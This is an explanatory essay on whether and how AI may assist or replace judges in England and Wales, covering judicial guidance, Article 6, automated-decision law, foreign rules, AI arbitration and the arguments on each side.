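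The position statement covers AI tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, and it isn't obvious that an HMCTS system for issuing default judgments would qualify. A simple check of dates would not need AI anyway. The limits probably don't prevent such a system, particularly as the homeowner can ask the court to set the judgment aside. If the claim were for an unspecified sum, such as compensation for a ruined floor, someone would have to decide what the damage was worth. That is a judicial decision, so the limits would clearly rule out software that made it.

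Vos would go further. In a speech on 30 April 2026, he predicted that dedicated programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*. The position statement leaves room for machines to inform a judge's decision, but it is hard to see how they could direct one without displacing the judge's reasoning or discretion.

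The government's planned AI assistants for the Crown Court would, among other tasks, identify cases that are ready for trial, Scottish Legal News reported. In England, judges are responsible for listing, which means deciding when the court will hear each case, and a delay matters a great deal to a defendant waiting in prison. If a judge uses the assistant's list as a starting point and also looks at the cases left off it, the assistant is supporting the judge. If cases that the software has not flagged are left to wait, it has taken over part of the judge's discretion, even though it has not determined the outcome of any case.

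### How a summary can shape the evidence

The retired Supreme Court judge Lord Sumption thinks AI can be valuable for summarising large amounts of material but should never take over the human role of judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Many judges would probably agree with both points, which are roughly what the position statement provides. But summarising evidence and assessing it are not entirely separate jobs.

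Summarising a document means deciding what to leave out. Suppose the driver in the traffic light case gives a 30-page witness statement and mentions on page 22 that she was late to collect her son. A summary might omit this and still be accurate in every sentence. A judge who read only the summary would not know to ask whether she had been hurrying. Leaving the detail out would amount to deciding that it didn't matter, which is part of assessing evidence, even if the judge still decided whom to believe.

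The same thing could have happened in *Evans*. McNall's doubts about HMRC's search depended heavily on eight missing documents and some old letters. A summary saying that the taxpayers "criticise the adequacy of HMRC's search" would have been true but left out the facts that made the criticism convincing. He evidently knew those facts, whether from the summaries or the documents.

Checking a summary for accuracy is not enough, because a judge can compare each sentence with the original and find every false statement without noticing an omission. To find omissions, the judge has to read the original and form a view of what matters in it. The October 2025 guidance requires judges to read the underlying documents, which deals with the worst version of the problem, but it does not specify whether to read them before or after the summary. A judge who starts with the summary may read a witness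 statement looking for the points the summary mentioned and skim the rest. Reading the documents first and using the summary as a reminder would be safer, although it would save less time.

The wording of the prompt matters too. A judge who asks for the weaknesses in the driver's account will get a different document from one who asks what she said. Birss pointed out in his April speech that these systems do not answer a question the same way every time, so two summaries of one statement might leave out different things even when the prompt is the same. A careful judge could ask for several summaries and compare them, but the comparison would not reveal anything they all left out.

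### Counsel, clerks and judicial assistants

One reply is that judges have always relied on other people to select material for them, and nobody thinks those people have replaced the judge. Barristers decide which documents to take the judge to, clerks prepare files, and judicial assistants write notes on cases. The comparison with AI is fair for checking a judgment for inconsistencies. Birss made a similar one in May, when he said that clerks and assistants could also do this check but that AI could do it in seconds.

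Barristers also summarise evidence for judges, but they do so in front of an opponent. In a dispute over building work, if the builder's barrister leaves out the cracked worktops, the homeowner or the homeowner's barrister will bring them up. The judge also knows that each barrister wants to win and allows for it. When a judge privately uses an AI summary, no opponent is there to correct it, and it looks neutral even when it isn't.

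Judicial assistants are a closer match for an AI tool that writes summaries. They work for the judge in private, and the parties don't normally see their notes, so anyone who objects to AI summaries only because they are private should object to judicial assistants as well. But a judge can ask an assistant what she left out and why, and will learn over several months what she tends to miss. A chatbot will also answer the question, but its answer is newly generated text and may not describe how it produced the summary. Most judges don't have an assistant. A district judge with a long list of small claims would be getting a new kind of help, and would have less time to check it than a Court of Appeal judge.

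Magistrates' courts offer a more useful comparison. Most magistrates are not lawyers, so a legal adviser sits with them. The adviser may remind them of the evidence but must not take part in finding the facts, which is quite close to the line the judiciary now wants to draw for AI. An adviser who gives the magistrates legal advice outside the courtroom must also tell the parties about it, so that they can point out mistakes. The four reported limits on AI include no similar safeguard for a summary or a list of issues.

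The other big difference is scale. A human assistant who pays too little attention to witnesses with poor English affects the cases of one judge, or perhaps a few. If every judge used a summarising tool with the same fault, it would recur in thousands of cases, and judges who compared notes might not notice because they would all get similar summaries. But the judiciary can test a shared tool for this kind of fault before any judge relies on it, which would be difficult with a human assistant.

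## Whether the law requires a human judge

An AI judge, meaning a system whose output settles a case without a human decision, would be unlawful in England and Wales today even if the judiciary withdrew its position statement. The main obstacle is the ordinary law on who can be a judge, which Parliament could change. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights would be harder to overcome. UK data protection law is the only one of the three that deals directly with automated decisions, but it does the least to prevent an AI judge.

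Parliament has passed no statute about AI judges, and Roe (2026), in *Justice by AI?*, noted that there is relatively little specific guidance on AI in the English courts. Whether a judge must be human therefore depends on laws whose drafters mostly had humans in mind.

### Who can be a judge

The King appoints High Court judges under the Senior Courts Act 1981. A candidate must normally have been a qualified barrister or solicitor for at least seven years. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 requires selection to be solely on merit and the candidate to be of good character. Judges swear an oath on appointment and must retire at 75. Magistrates need no legal qualification, but the Lady Chief Justice appoints them, and they also take the oath.

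None of these rules expressly requires a judge to be human, because nobody had reason to write that down. But software can't qualify as a solicitor or swear an oath. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar gap in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), in which Stephen Thaler wanted to name his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of two products. The Patents Act 1977 did not expressly exclude machines, but the court held that an inventor must be a natural person. The court would almost certainly read the law on judges the same way.

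A human judge also could not remain the judge in name while software decided the cases. Judicial powers belong to the court and its judges, who cannot delegate them freely. Parliament had to legislate in 2018 to widen the range of judicial functions that authorised court staff may exercise, and it has passed no equivalent Act for software. If a district judge let software decide small claims and send out orders the judge had not read, the losing parties would have very strong grounds for appeal.

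Therefore, the law on judicial office effectively forbids AI judges, though not explicitly. To that extent, the position statement only restates existing law, and the judiciary could not lift the ban by publishing a new policy.

The judiciary had more choice over the other limits that Scottish Legal News reported, which bar AI from displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The law already requires independent judgment, but the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Crinion* despite the judge's heavy copying. If the judiciary dropped these limits, judges could probably rely on AI a good deal more than they may now and still act lawfully.

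### Article 6 and the meaning of a tribunal

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between the 46 members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 6 entitles anyone facing a criminal charge or a decision on their civil rights to a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for public authorities, including courts, to breach this right unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice.

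Article 6 doesn't mention humans, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has not decided whether an AI system could be a tribunal. Its most useful judgment on "established by law" is about favouritism in appointing judges. In 2017, when Iceland's justice minister chose 15 judges for a new Court of Appeal, she replaced four of the candidates an expert committee had ranked highest with four others. One of the replacements later sat in the appeal of a man convicted of a driving offence.

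In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the irregular appointment of a judge breached Article 6. Leloup (2020) explains that the judgment extended the right to a tribunal established by law to cover how judges are appointed. The court held that selecting judges on merit, through a rigorous process, is part of what makes a body a tribunal. Merit included moral integrity as well as technical competence.

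An AI judge that a minister introduced without a statute would clearly fail this test, but the result is less certain if a statute authorised it. The government could test a system's competence on thousands of old cases, which no one can do with a human candidate. It is much less clear what moral integrity would mean for software. The court was considering a politician's interference with appointments, so its wording is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a machine.

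Vos (2025), then Master of the Rolls, concluded in *Keynote Speech* that an AI system is "probably not" an independent or impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. His first reason was that a machine's programming and training dictate its answers, but he conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too. In his view, the crucial difference is that machines cannot have emotions or show mercy.

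This is a good reason to want a human judge but a weaker reason to call a machine dependent or partial. The usual concern about independence is whether the government or a party can influence the judge. *Why a Human Court?* divides independence into a judge's own resistance to outside pressure and the institutional arrangements that protect the judge. An AI judge's institutional protection would have an obvious weakness if a government department could retrain it, which no department can do to a human judge. Parliament could reduce the problem by putting the judiciary in charge of the system.

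Impartiality has a subjective and an objective side. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, part of a handbook on human rights and AI, explains that a tribunal must be free of personal prejudice and must also offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about its impartiality. Software has no personal ties to the parties, but its training may have biased it against certain kinds of witness, and the parties may be unable to find out. The handbook suggests that the parties should know what an AI system does in their case, what criteria it uses, and how it might affect the result. It adds that humans should oversee decisions.

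Lefley's *AI in the Courtroom* proposes human dignity as a further principle for interpreting Article 6, because dignity includes protection from dehumanisation. The Strasbourg court has not adopted this principle, but if it did, an AI judge might breach Article 6 even if it were perfectly accurate and unbiased.

The court would probably look closely at the facts instead of starting with a general rule about machines. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the defendants complained that they could not see all the data in the prosecutors' electronic disclosure system. The court accepted that refusing access to at least one set of data raised an issue. It still found no breach, because the prosecution didn't know what was in the full collection either and the defendants had never formally asked a court to order access. The case concerned software used by prosecutors, which is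 easier to accept than software that gives the verdict.

Vos also suggested that if a machine can't be a tribunal, any judicial decision informed by machine learning might breach Article 6. That seems too strong, because a judge who reads an AI summary and then decides for herself is still the tribunal, just as she is after reading a barrister's written argument. Article 6 would become a problem if she stopped deciding for herself. So Article 6 does not expressly forbid an AI judge, but it makes one very difficult to defend, at least where no human will ever look at the case.

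### The new rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law, used to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*). Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to more permissive rules based on safeguards.

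Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". It is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect. In the kitchen dispute, an order for the homeowner to pay the builder £8,000 has a legal effect. If software decided the claim and a judge clicked "approve" without reading anything, the decision would probably also count as solely automated.

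This would not make it illegal. The organisation responsible would have to tell the homeowner about the decision and let him make representations, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as medical records. If the homeowner had cut his hand on a cracked worktop and claimed compensation, the software could not decide from his medical records unless he explicitly consented or the law required or authorised the automated decision for reasons of substantial public interest. (A contract can also justify such a decision, but that would hardly apply to a court.)

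The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts courts acting in a judicial capacity from many duties, such as giving people copies of their data. The exemption doesn't cover the rules on automated decisions, so on the wording those rules apply to judges. But under section 117, in the part of the Act headed *The Information Commissioner* (2018), the data protection regulator has no functions over courts acting judicially. If an AI judge ignored the safeguards, the homeowner would therefore have to persuade a human judge to enforce them.

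The High Court has also interpreted the "judicial capacity" exemption broadly, to protect judicial independence. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the court held in *X v The Transcription Agency* (2023) that the term can include a judge's communications with court staff and outside companies, even after judgment. If HMCTS ran a system that issued decisions, the court would have to consider whether the system was acting as a court or as part of the administration. The regulator could step in only if it was acting as part of the administration.

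The Act also lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve them. A minister could in theory declare that a few seconds of a judge's attention was enough. That would settle the question only for data protection purposes, and the judge would still have to decide the case.

Data protection law permits an AI judge subject to safeguards, and sets stricter conditions when the case involves sensitive data. It contains the only UK rules written specifically for decisions by machines, and they give less protection than people might expect.

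### What Parliament could change

Parliament could create an AI tribunal by passing an Act that defined the tribunal's powers and disapplied the rules on appointment. English courts would have to follow the Act even if it breached Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the Human Rights Act, they can only declare a statute incompatible with the Convention, and the statute stays in force. But the Convention would still bind the UK, so the losing party could take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. If they won, the UK would have to comply with the judgment.

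A lot would depend on what Parliament called the AI stage and what came after it. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the Strasbourg court allowed officials to punish minor traffic offences as long as the driver could take the case to a proper tribunal. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), by contrast, the first decision came from an ordinary criminal court, and the Strasbourg court held that an appeal could not make up for that court's lack of impartiality. Parliament would therefore run less legal risk by making the AI stage an administrative step, followed by a full rehearing before a human judge, than by calling the software a court. The judge would have to be able to reconsider the facts as well as the law.

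In the kitchen dispute, software might propose that the builder receive £5,000, and either side could ask for a human judge within 28 days. Vos thought people with injury claims might prefer something like this to waiting two years for a similar figure. He also saw the danger that machines would end up making final decisions by default. The homeowner might not ask for a judge because he doesn't know about the deadline or assumes the computer must be right.

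Parliament has already allowed one kind of judicial decision without a judge. Under the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, as amended by a 2022 Act, an adult accused of certain minor offences that carry no prison sentence may be offered the option of pleading guilty online and accepting a standard penalty. If they accept, the law treats them as convicted by a magistrates' court, although no magistrate has seen the case. The fine is fixed, and the prosecutor sets the costs and, up to a cap, any compensation.

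The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* (2024) accompanied draft regulations covering three offences: travelling by train without a ticket, travelling by tram without a ticket, and fishing without a rod licence. Defendants could still choose a magistrate or a hearing, and would have a short cooling-off period. The minister, Mike Freer, declared the scheme compatible with the Convention. In an earlier consultation, 20% of respondents opposed the idea, and the lack of a judge was one of their reasons.

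Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'* reports that the ministry insisted nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm". The ministry later called the process "entirely automated" in a memorandum. Both descriptions are fair. The computer issues the conviction, but it doesn't weigh evidence or choose a sentence, because the defendant has admitted the offence and regulations have fixed the fine.

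A magistrates' court can set the conviction aside if it seems unjust. A magistrate sitting alone can grant an application to do this but can't refuse one. If it looks likely to fail, the magistrate must pass it to a larger bench, at a hearing the parties can attend. So a person who regrets accepting a conviction online gets more human attention than most people who plead guilty to fare evasion. The scheme is a useful precedent for automating undisputed cases, but it provides very little support for letting AI decide disputed facts, such as whether a traffic light was red.

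### Rules in other countries

Most foreign and international rules on judicial AI also keep the final decision with a human, but their legal force varies widely.

The EU's AI Act is binding law in the EU but not in the UK. It permits AI in courts but classes some of it as high-risk, including systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Vos thought the definition might cover only tools that advise judges, but that excluding systems that decide cases themselves would be surprising. Recital 61 states that final decision-making must remain a human activity, but a recital helps courts interpret the Act and does not itself impose a duty.

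Makers and users of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements such as record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to court systems. The Act largely leaves out administrative uses such as anonymisation, whereas the English position statement requires a judge to approve those outputs too.

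Italy has gone further than the EU. In a submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, the European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA, 2025) described an Italian bill that allows AI to support administrative tasks but reserves interpretation, the evaluation of evidence and judgment to human judges. The bill became law in September 2025. Its limits are close to the English ones, but removing them would take a new statute, while the English judiciary could change its policy without legislation.

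The Special Rapporteur was collecting views for a 2025 report on AI in judicial systems. Such reports advise governments but do not bind them. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI for courts, which are also non-binding advice, call for effective access to a human judge. This standard is looser than England's, because it might allow software to decide a case first if a human judge would rehear it on request.

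New York's court system announced an interim policy on AI on 10 October 2025. *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use* (Getman, 2025) reports that the policy applies to all of the system's judges and other employees, and to any device they use for court work, including their own. Its scope is clearer than that of the English rules, which are split between the position statement and the older guidance. Like the English statement, though, it is a policy the courts made themselves and can revise.

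| Text | Whom it binds | Compared with England |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of AI systems in the EU | Regulates high-risk court tools; the human-decision principle is only in a recital |
| Italy's 2025 law | Italian courts | Similar limits, but in a statute |
| Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI | Nobody | Access to a human judge, which might come after an AI decision |
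| New York's interim policy | The state courts' judges and staff | Expressly covers all judges and their own devices |
| Victorian Law Reform Commission's recommendation | Nobody, unless the courts or government adopt it | Similar line between deciding and supporting |

Vos said China already uses AI in several kinds of judicial decision-making, and some other jurisdictions use machines to guide or direct judges and make their decisions more consistent. Under the English limits, a machine could not direct a judge.

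### When the parties agree to an AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept the decision, or award, of someone they have chosen. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. According to Sinnott, this was the first time a major arbitral institution had let parties choose an AI arbitrator.

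The association, or AAA, says the parties first submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised their submissions accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Both sides must agree to use the system. Its developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to AAA-ICDR.

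The name is therefore misleading, because no case is decided solely by AI. Still, the software proposes a result before the human has formed a view, and the English limits probably forbid that. A court could usefully copy the step in which the parties check the summary, since the builder would notice if the software had left out his "natural variation" argument. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports that the association expects a typical low-value case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would be a fairly modest reduction in exchange for letting the software write the first draft of the decision.

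Consent changes the legal question because people can partly give up their Article 6 right to a fair hearing. A court takes its power from the state, and defendants can't refuse to be sued there, so the state has to provide a proper tribunal. In arbitration, the power comes from the parties' agreement, so the legal argument is mostly about whether they really agreed, and to what.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Key Theme* on arbitration says that an agreement to arbitrate may not be voluntary even when no law requires it. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had accepted sports arbitration because she could not otherwise compete professionally. The court treated the arbitration as compulsory, so she kept her Article 6 rights. In *Beg S.p.a. v. Italy* (2021), the court found that a company that had gone to arbitration had not also unequivocally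 given up its right to an impartial arbitrator. By the same reasoning, agreeing to arbitration in general should not count as agreeing to an AI arbitrator.

English law would create a further difficulty if the software issued the award alone. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends when the arbitrator dies, which suggests that Parliament expected a human. The parties might avoid this difficulty by agreeing in an ordinary contract to accept whatever figure the software produced, much as people do with a surveyor's valuation. Two construction companies with lawyers could sensibly do so. A homeowner who found the same term in the small print of a kitchen contract could challenge it as unfair, and a human judge would decide whether it bound him.

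## The arguments for and against letting AI decide cases

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position statement contains little argument for keeping human judges. It requires AI to support the administration of justice and protect its integrity, safeguard judicial independence and maintain public confidence. An AI judge would not obviously fail these tests. Its supporters could say that it passed them all if it decided small claims accurately, if no minister or company could interfere with it, and if the public trusted it.

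Senior judges have argued the point more fully in speeches and articles, which give their own views and not the judiciary's policy. In *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), a speech to an Oxford conference in May, the Supreme Court judge Lord Briggs asked what human judges contribute and who should decide whether to keep them. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued against AI judges in a newspaper article in June. Vos discussed the subject in Edinburgh in April and in Sydney in August, while he was still Master of the Rolls. Birss has said more about how he uses AI than about why it shouldn't decide cases. He was due to lecture on "AI and Legal Reasoning" in Glasgow on 20 November, according to Scottish Legal News.

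### Delay, cost and unheard claims

The best argument for AI judges is that people wait so long for a human one. In early 2025, small claims took about 50 weeks on average to reach trial, according to Ministry of Justice statistics. The Crown Court had nearly 80,000 open cases that September.

Lord Briggs expects conditions in the civil courts to get much worse, and predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. Anyone with a grievance can now describe it to a chatbot and get a passable claim, free or for a small subscription. The chatbot drafts the claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it. The extra reading may already be a burden. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, reported that Birss had suggested a strict page limit to help judges who were struggling with AI-drafted claims.

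Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for the obvious answer, hiring more judges, partly because most people would put the criminal courts first. The civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. He also rejects raising fees to limit the number of claims, citing the 2017 *UNISON* case, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims.

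AI summaries and chronologies would save time, but Briggs thinks they won't raise productivity nearly enough, because humans would still be running every case. This is a serious challenge to the position statement, because if he is right, the queue of cases would still grow even if the judiciary adopted every safe tool on the market. Sumption also expects modest gains and thinks ministers may be "disappointed", but he doesn't conclude that AI should decide cases.

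Cost keeps other people out of court. A lawyer's bill for a dispute over a few hundred pounds can easily exceed the sum at stake, and the winner of a small claim usually can't recover it. In his Edinburgh speech, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) estimated that 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year, counting those as minor as an argument with a utility company. The County Court receives fewer than two million claims a year, most of them from businesses chasing debts. Many of the remaining disputes are presumably settled or dropped. Some must be good claims that are never heard, and more of these would be brought if people could get a cheap decision within a day.

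AI might also treat similar cases more consistently than judges do. Two district judges can reach different results in near-identical disputes, and probably nobody will notice. Vos's favourite example is compensation for injuries. He told his Edinburgh audience about a report by the French group Le Club des Juristes that recommended considering algorithms for this work. On this view, setting the sum is largely mechanical once the machine has all the recent awards to compare. But a company that faces thousands of similar claims could exploit this consistency by practising on a similar model until it found the wording that usually wins, which it can't do with a district judge.

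Human judges also make mistakes and have biases. In his Sydney lecture, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) warned against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". It is fair to compare AI with the judges people actually get, who may be tired, rushed or unable to hear the case for a year, and for many people with getting no decision at all. How accurately AI decides cases is a separate question, which experiments can help to answer. Most of the arguments for human judges are meant to hold even if the software is very good.

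### Accountability

A court can take away someone's money, home or liberty. According to the argument from accountability, whoever has this power should have to answer for using it, and because software can't, a human must make the decision. The position statement reflects the same concern in a sentence, quoted by Rose, that keeps the judge "fully accountable". Briggs adds that judges and lawyers practise a vocation under professional standards, and that judges swear an oath; an AI system swears no oath and has no reputation to lose.

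But judges answer for their decisions less than this suggests. The losing party generally can't sue the judge, and the disciplinary system deals with misconduct, not honest mistakes. The loser gets reasons for the decision and may be able to appeal. An AI court could offer both, and HMCTS could answer for its software much as a hospital answers for a faulty scanner.

People can only really answer for what they control. If a minister had to explain the software's decisions to Parliament, the minister would want some say in them, which judicial independence exists to prevent. A human judge can take responsibility for a decision without a boss directing it. But this argument mostly supports having a judge who can correct a wrong decision, and doesn't show that a judge has to decide every case.

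### Giving the real reasons

A person who loses a case needs to know why, partly to decide whether to appeal. An explanation helps only if it gives the reasons that actually led to the decision. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer. If an AI judge did this, the loser would not get a proper account of the decision, however good the decision was.

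Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division, warned in *The Mayflower Lecture 2025* (Sharp, 2025) that opaque "black box" processes could undermine the values behind the law's legitimacy if not properly regulated. She drew on Sir Edward Coke, the judge who told James I in 1607 that the king could not decide cases in person. Coke argued that law requires an "artificial reason" gained through long study and experience, not just natural intelligence. This precedent is slightly awkward for opponents of AI judges, because a large language model can be trained on more cases than Coke could have read.

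Human reasons aren't fully transparent either. A judge may take a dislike to a pushy landlord in the first five minutes, find respectable grounds for ruling against him, and sincerely believe that the grounds came first. Nobody can inspect the judge's thoughts to check. An investigator can't repeat a trial before the same judge without her remembering the first one, but can at least run the same case through software again with one fact changed. If a claim succeeds when the claimant is called Smith and fails when she is called Hussain, something other than the stated reasons affected the outcome.

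This is a good reply, but somebody has to run the tests, and the loser of a small claim cannot. She would have to rely on a general assurance that the system's stated reasons are the real ones, without knowing whether that was true in her case. A judge who gives false reasons also knows, or can come to realise, that they are false, and can be ashamed of that and change the decision. The argument from reasons therefore has some force against present systems, but it would lose much of it if researchers learned to check reliably why a model gave a particular answer.

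### Mercy, credibility and discretion

Some legal questions are partly about what it is like to be a person. A judge may have to decide whether a wife's fear of her husband was reasonable, whether a hesitant witness is lying or just embarrassed, or whether a young thief deserves another chance. One argument against letting AI decide cases is that nobody can judge such things well without having been afraid, embarrassed or young.

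In an article reported by Scottish Legal News, Sumption wrote that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings" and that judging is more than logic, because "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". Briggs is more cautious. He describes judges as dispensing justice, equity (roughly, fairness when a strict rule would be harsh) and mercy, and suggests that humans are at least better than robots at the last two. He thinks humans are currently better at reasoning too, but accepts that this may change.

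Some people doubt that human involvement matters so much. Richard Susskind, a law professor who has long forecast that technology would transform legal work, argues that lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to protect most of their role (Rose, 2026, *Susskind*). *The AI fear keeping a chief justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reported that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, fears AI might one day be as learned as human judges and produce more predictable and fairer outcomes. He suggested that AI would still lack conscious experience, and that without it the law might become "inhuman". Litigants might accept this if the results were fairer.

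In *SS (Sri Lanka) v Home Secretary* (2018), the Court of Appeal warned against judging whether witnesses are truthful by how they look and sound. Nervousness can make an honest person seem shifty, and a practised liar can be charming. This weakens Sumption's point about human impressions, at least on questions of credibility. A system that ignored a witness's manner and compared her story with the documents might do better than some judges.

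It weakens the point about mercy less. Suppose software could predict very accurately what sentence most judges would pass on the young thief. If it recommended a suspended sentence because similar offenders usually got one, it would have found the normal sentence, but it would be odd to say it had shown him mercy. Mercy seems to require someone who could have been harsher and chose not to be. This is a good reason to keep human judges for sentencing, and probably for cases about children, but it has very little bearing on small consumer disputes, such as whether a shop should refund the price of a toaster.

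### Acceptance by the losing side

Courts rely on most losing parties complying without being forced. Sumption predicts that people will accept a bad result less readily if it seems to come from a machine. If he is right, AI judges would weaken the courts' authority even if their decisions were no worse. Vos similarly said in Edinburgh that justice depends as much on people's confidence in the system as on precise outcomes. He also thinks that people need time to understand and accept a decision, and that a machine's speed does not help them do so.

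Sumption's claim is a prediction about how people will behave, and Vos mentioned some evidence against it in Sydney. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, and reportedly resolves 90% of them with no human involved. Its users seem to put up with this. Vos expects litigants to trust machine-made decisions too, once somebody shows they are at least as reliable as human ones. He said in Edinburgh that younger people are less hostile to the idea than most of his audience.

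The eBay figures are weaker evidence than they seem. People choose to trade on eBay, the sums are mostly small, and a user who dislikes the outcome can still go to court. A court has to settle the dispute finally, and it can send bailiffs to enforce its decision. People's acceptance of an online shop's refund policy is little evidence of how a father would react if software decided that he could see his daughter only once a month.

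The argument also has a moral version, which doesn't depend on how people feel. On this view, those who use force against a member of a community, on the community's behalf, should belong to it and live under the same laws. Juries and lay magistrates directly reflect this idea. A defender of AI could reply that Parliament represents the community and could authorise a machine to act for it, just as it authorises speed cameras. But a camera only supplies evidence, and a driver who disputes it can go before a magistrate. The moral version is attractive in serious cases, but in small ones many people would presumably give up being judged by a fellow citizen if it saved them a year's wait, and it would be strange to insist on a human judge for their own good.

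Delay also damages confidence. Vos ended his Sydney lecture by warning that a justice system that fails to modernise could become irrelevant, and he called that the greatest possible threat to the rule of law.

### Developing the law

English judges make law as well as apply it. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that she said contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held by three to two that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the person who consumed its product, even if someone else had bought it. An AI trained on the earlier cases would probably have ruled against her.

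Vos argues that human society will keep changing and that humans should adapt legal principles to it. In his view, some cases require a choice about how people should treat each other, and people should make such choices for themselves, so human judges are necessary. His argument is about who should have the authority to adopt a new principle, and he doesn't claim that a machine couldn't invent one. A modern language model could easily have drafted the winning argument in *Donoghue* if asked.

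This argument against AI looks weak for small claims, because a district judge's decision on a faulty kettle sets no precedent. Parliament could let machines handle routine disputes and leave new questions to the higher courts. But appeal courts can only develop the law in the cases that reach them. If people with small claims rarely challenged the software, appeal courts might not examine an unfair but common contract term for years, while the system kept applying the old rule and perhaps learned from its own decisions.

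Letting AI decide cases could also affect the supply of senior judges, who learn to judge by deciding ordinary cases. Briggs asked how good it would be for judges' skills if they mostly reviewed drafts that an AI had started. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, has predicted that AI may lead to a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it, according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. They would still need ordinary cases to learn from.

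### Independence from the system's builder

Judicial independence is one of the position statement's concerns, and Briggs extends it to the ownership of AI. A handful of large corporations, mainly American, own the platforms that supply AI legal services. They owe the UK no loyalty and, in his view, the UK does not regulate them. He said, presumably not quite seriously, that the companies are "just there to make money, and maybe one day to rule the world". If a judge must be independent of outside interests, and whoever builds an AI judge can shape its decisions, a court that used a company's AI judge would not be independent.

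If HMCTS ran the system instead, the court would depend on the government, which is often a party to cases. Putting judges in charge would help, but they would still depend on ministers for funding and on engineers to tell them what the system was doing. Someone would also have to choose a model to build it on, and nearly all the best ones come from American or Chinese companies.

Independence is probably the hardest of these arguments to answer with better technology, because a more capable AI judge would still have an owner. A single update could make thousands of decisions slightly more favourable to landlords, by accident or on purpose, and each decision would still look reasonable, though regular testing by outsiders might reveal the change. A company that wanted to influence human judges would have to approach them one by one, and some would report it. A sceptic could say that courts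 already depend on Microsoft for their email and nobody thinks this corrupts their judgments, but an email program doesn't decide who wins.

This argument also applies more widely than the others, because a company whose software summarises evidence for every judge in the country has some influence over decisions too. The judiciary can't consistently rely on it to reject AI judges and then ignore it when buying tools for human ones.

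### Whether the choice belongs to judges

Briggs thinks the public, not the judiciary, should choose between human judges and robots, because the public uses the courts and pays for them. He calls this the democratic question. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or be financially ruined. He thinks the line between the two kinds of case is hard to define and may move.

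Judges also have an obvious interest in whether AI should decide cases. Briggs said that he wanted to preserve judges' usefulness, and Vos warned that lawyers and judges would lose public trust if they looked protectionist. The position statement does little to take the choice away from the public, since AI judges would already be unlawful without a new Act. If ministers proposed such an Act, the judiciary's policy would be an opening position in the debate and should not settle it.

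Leaving the choice to the public is also risky, because most voters have never been to court and may not expect to go. They might choose cheap AI rulings for people accused of crimes or behind with their rent, and keep human judges for the sort of case they can imagine having themselves. Parliament can allow for this by protecting cases in which the state or a powerful company faces someone with few resources.

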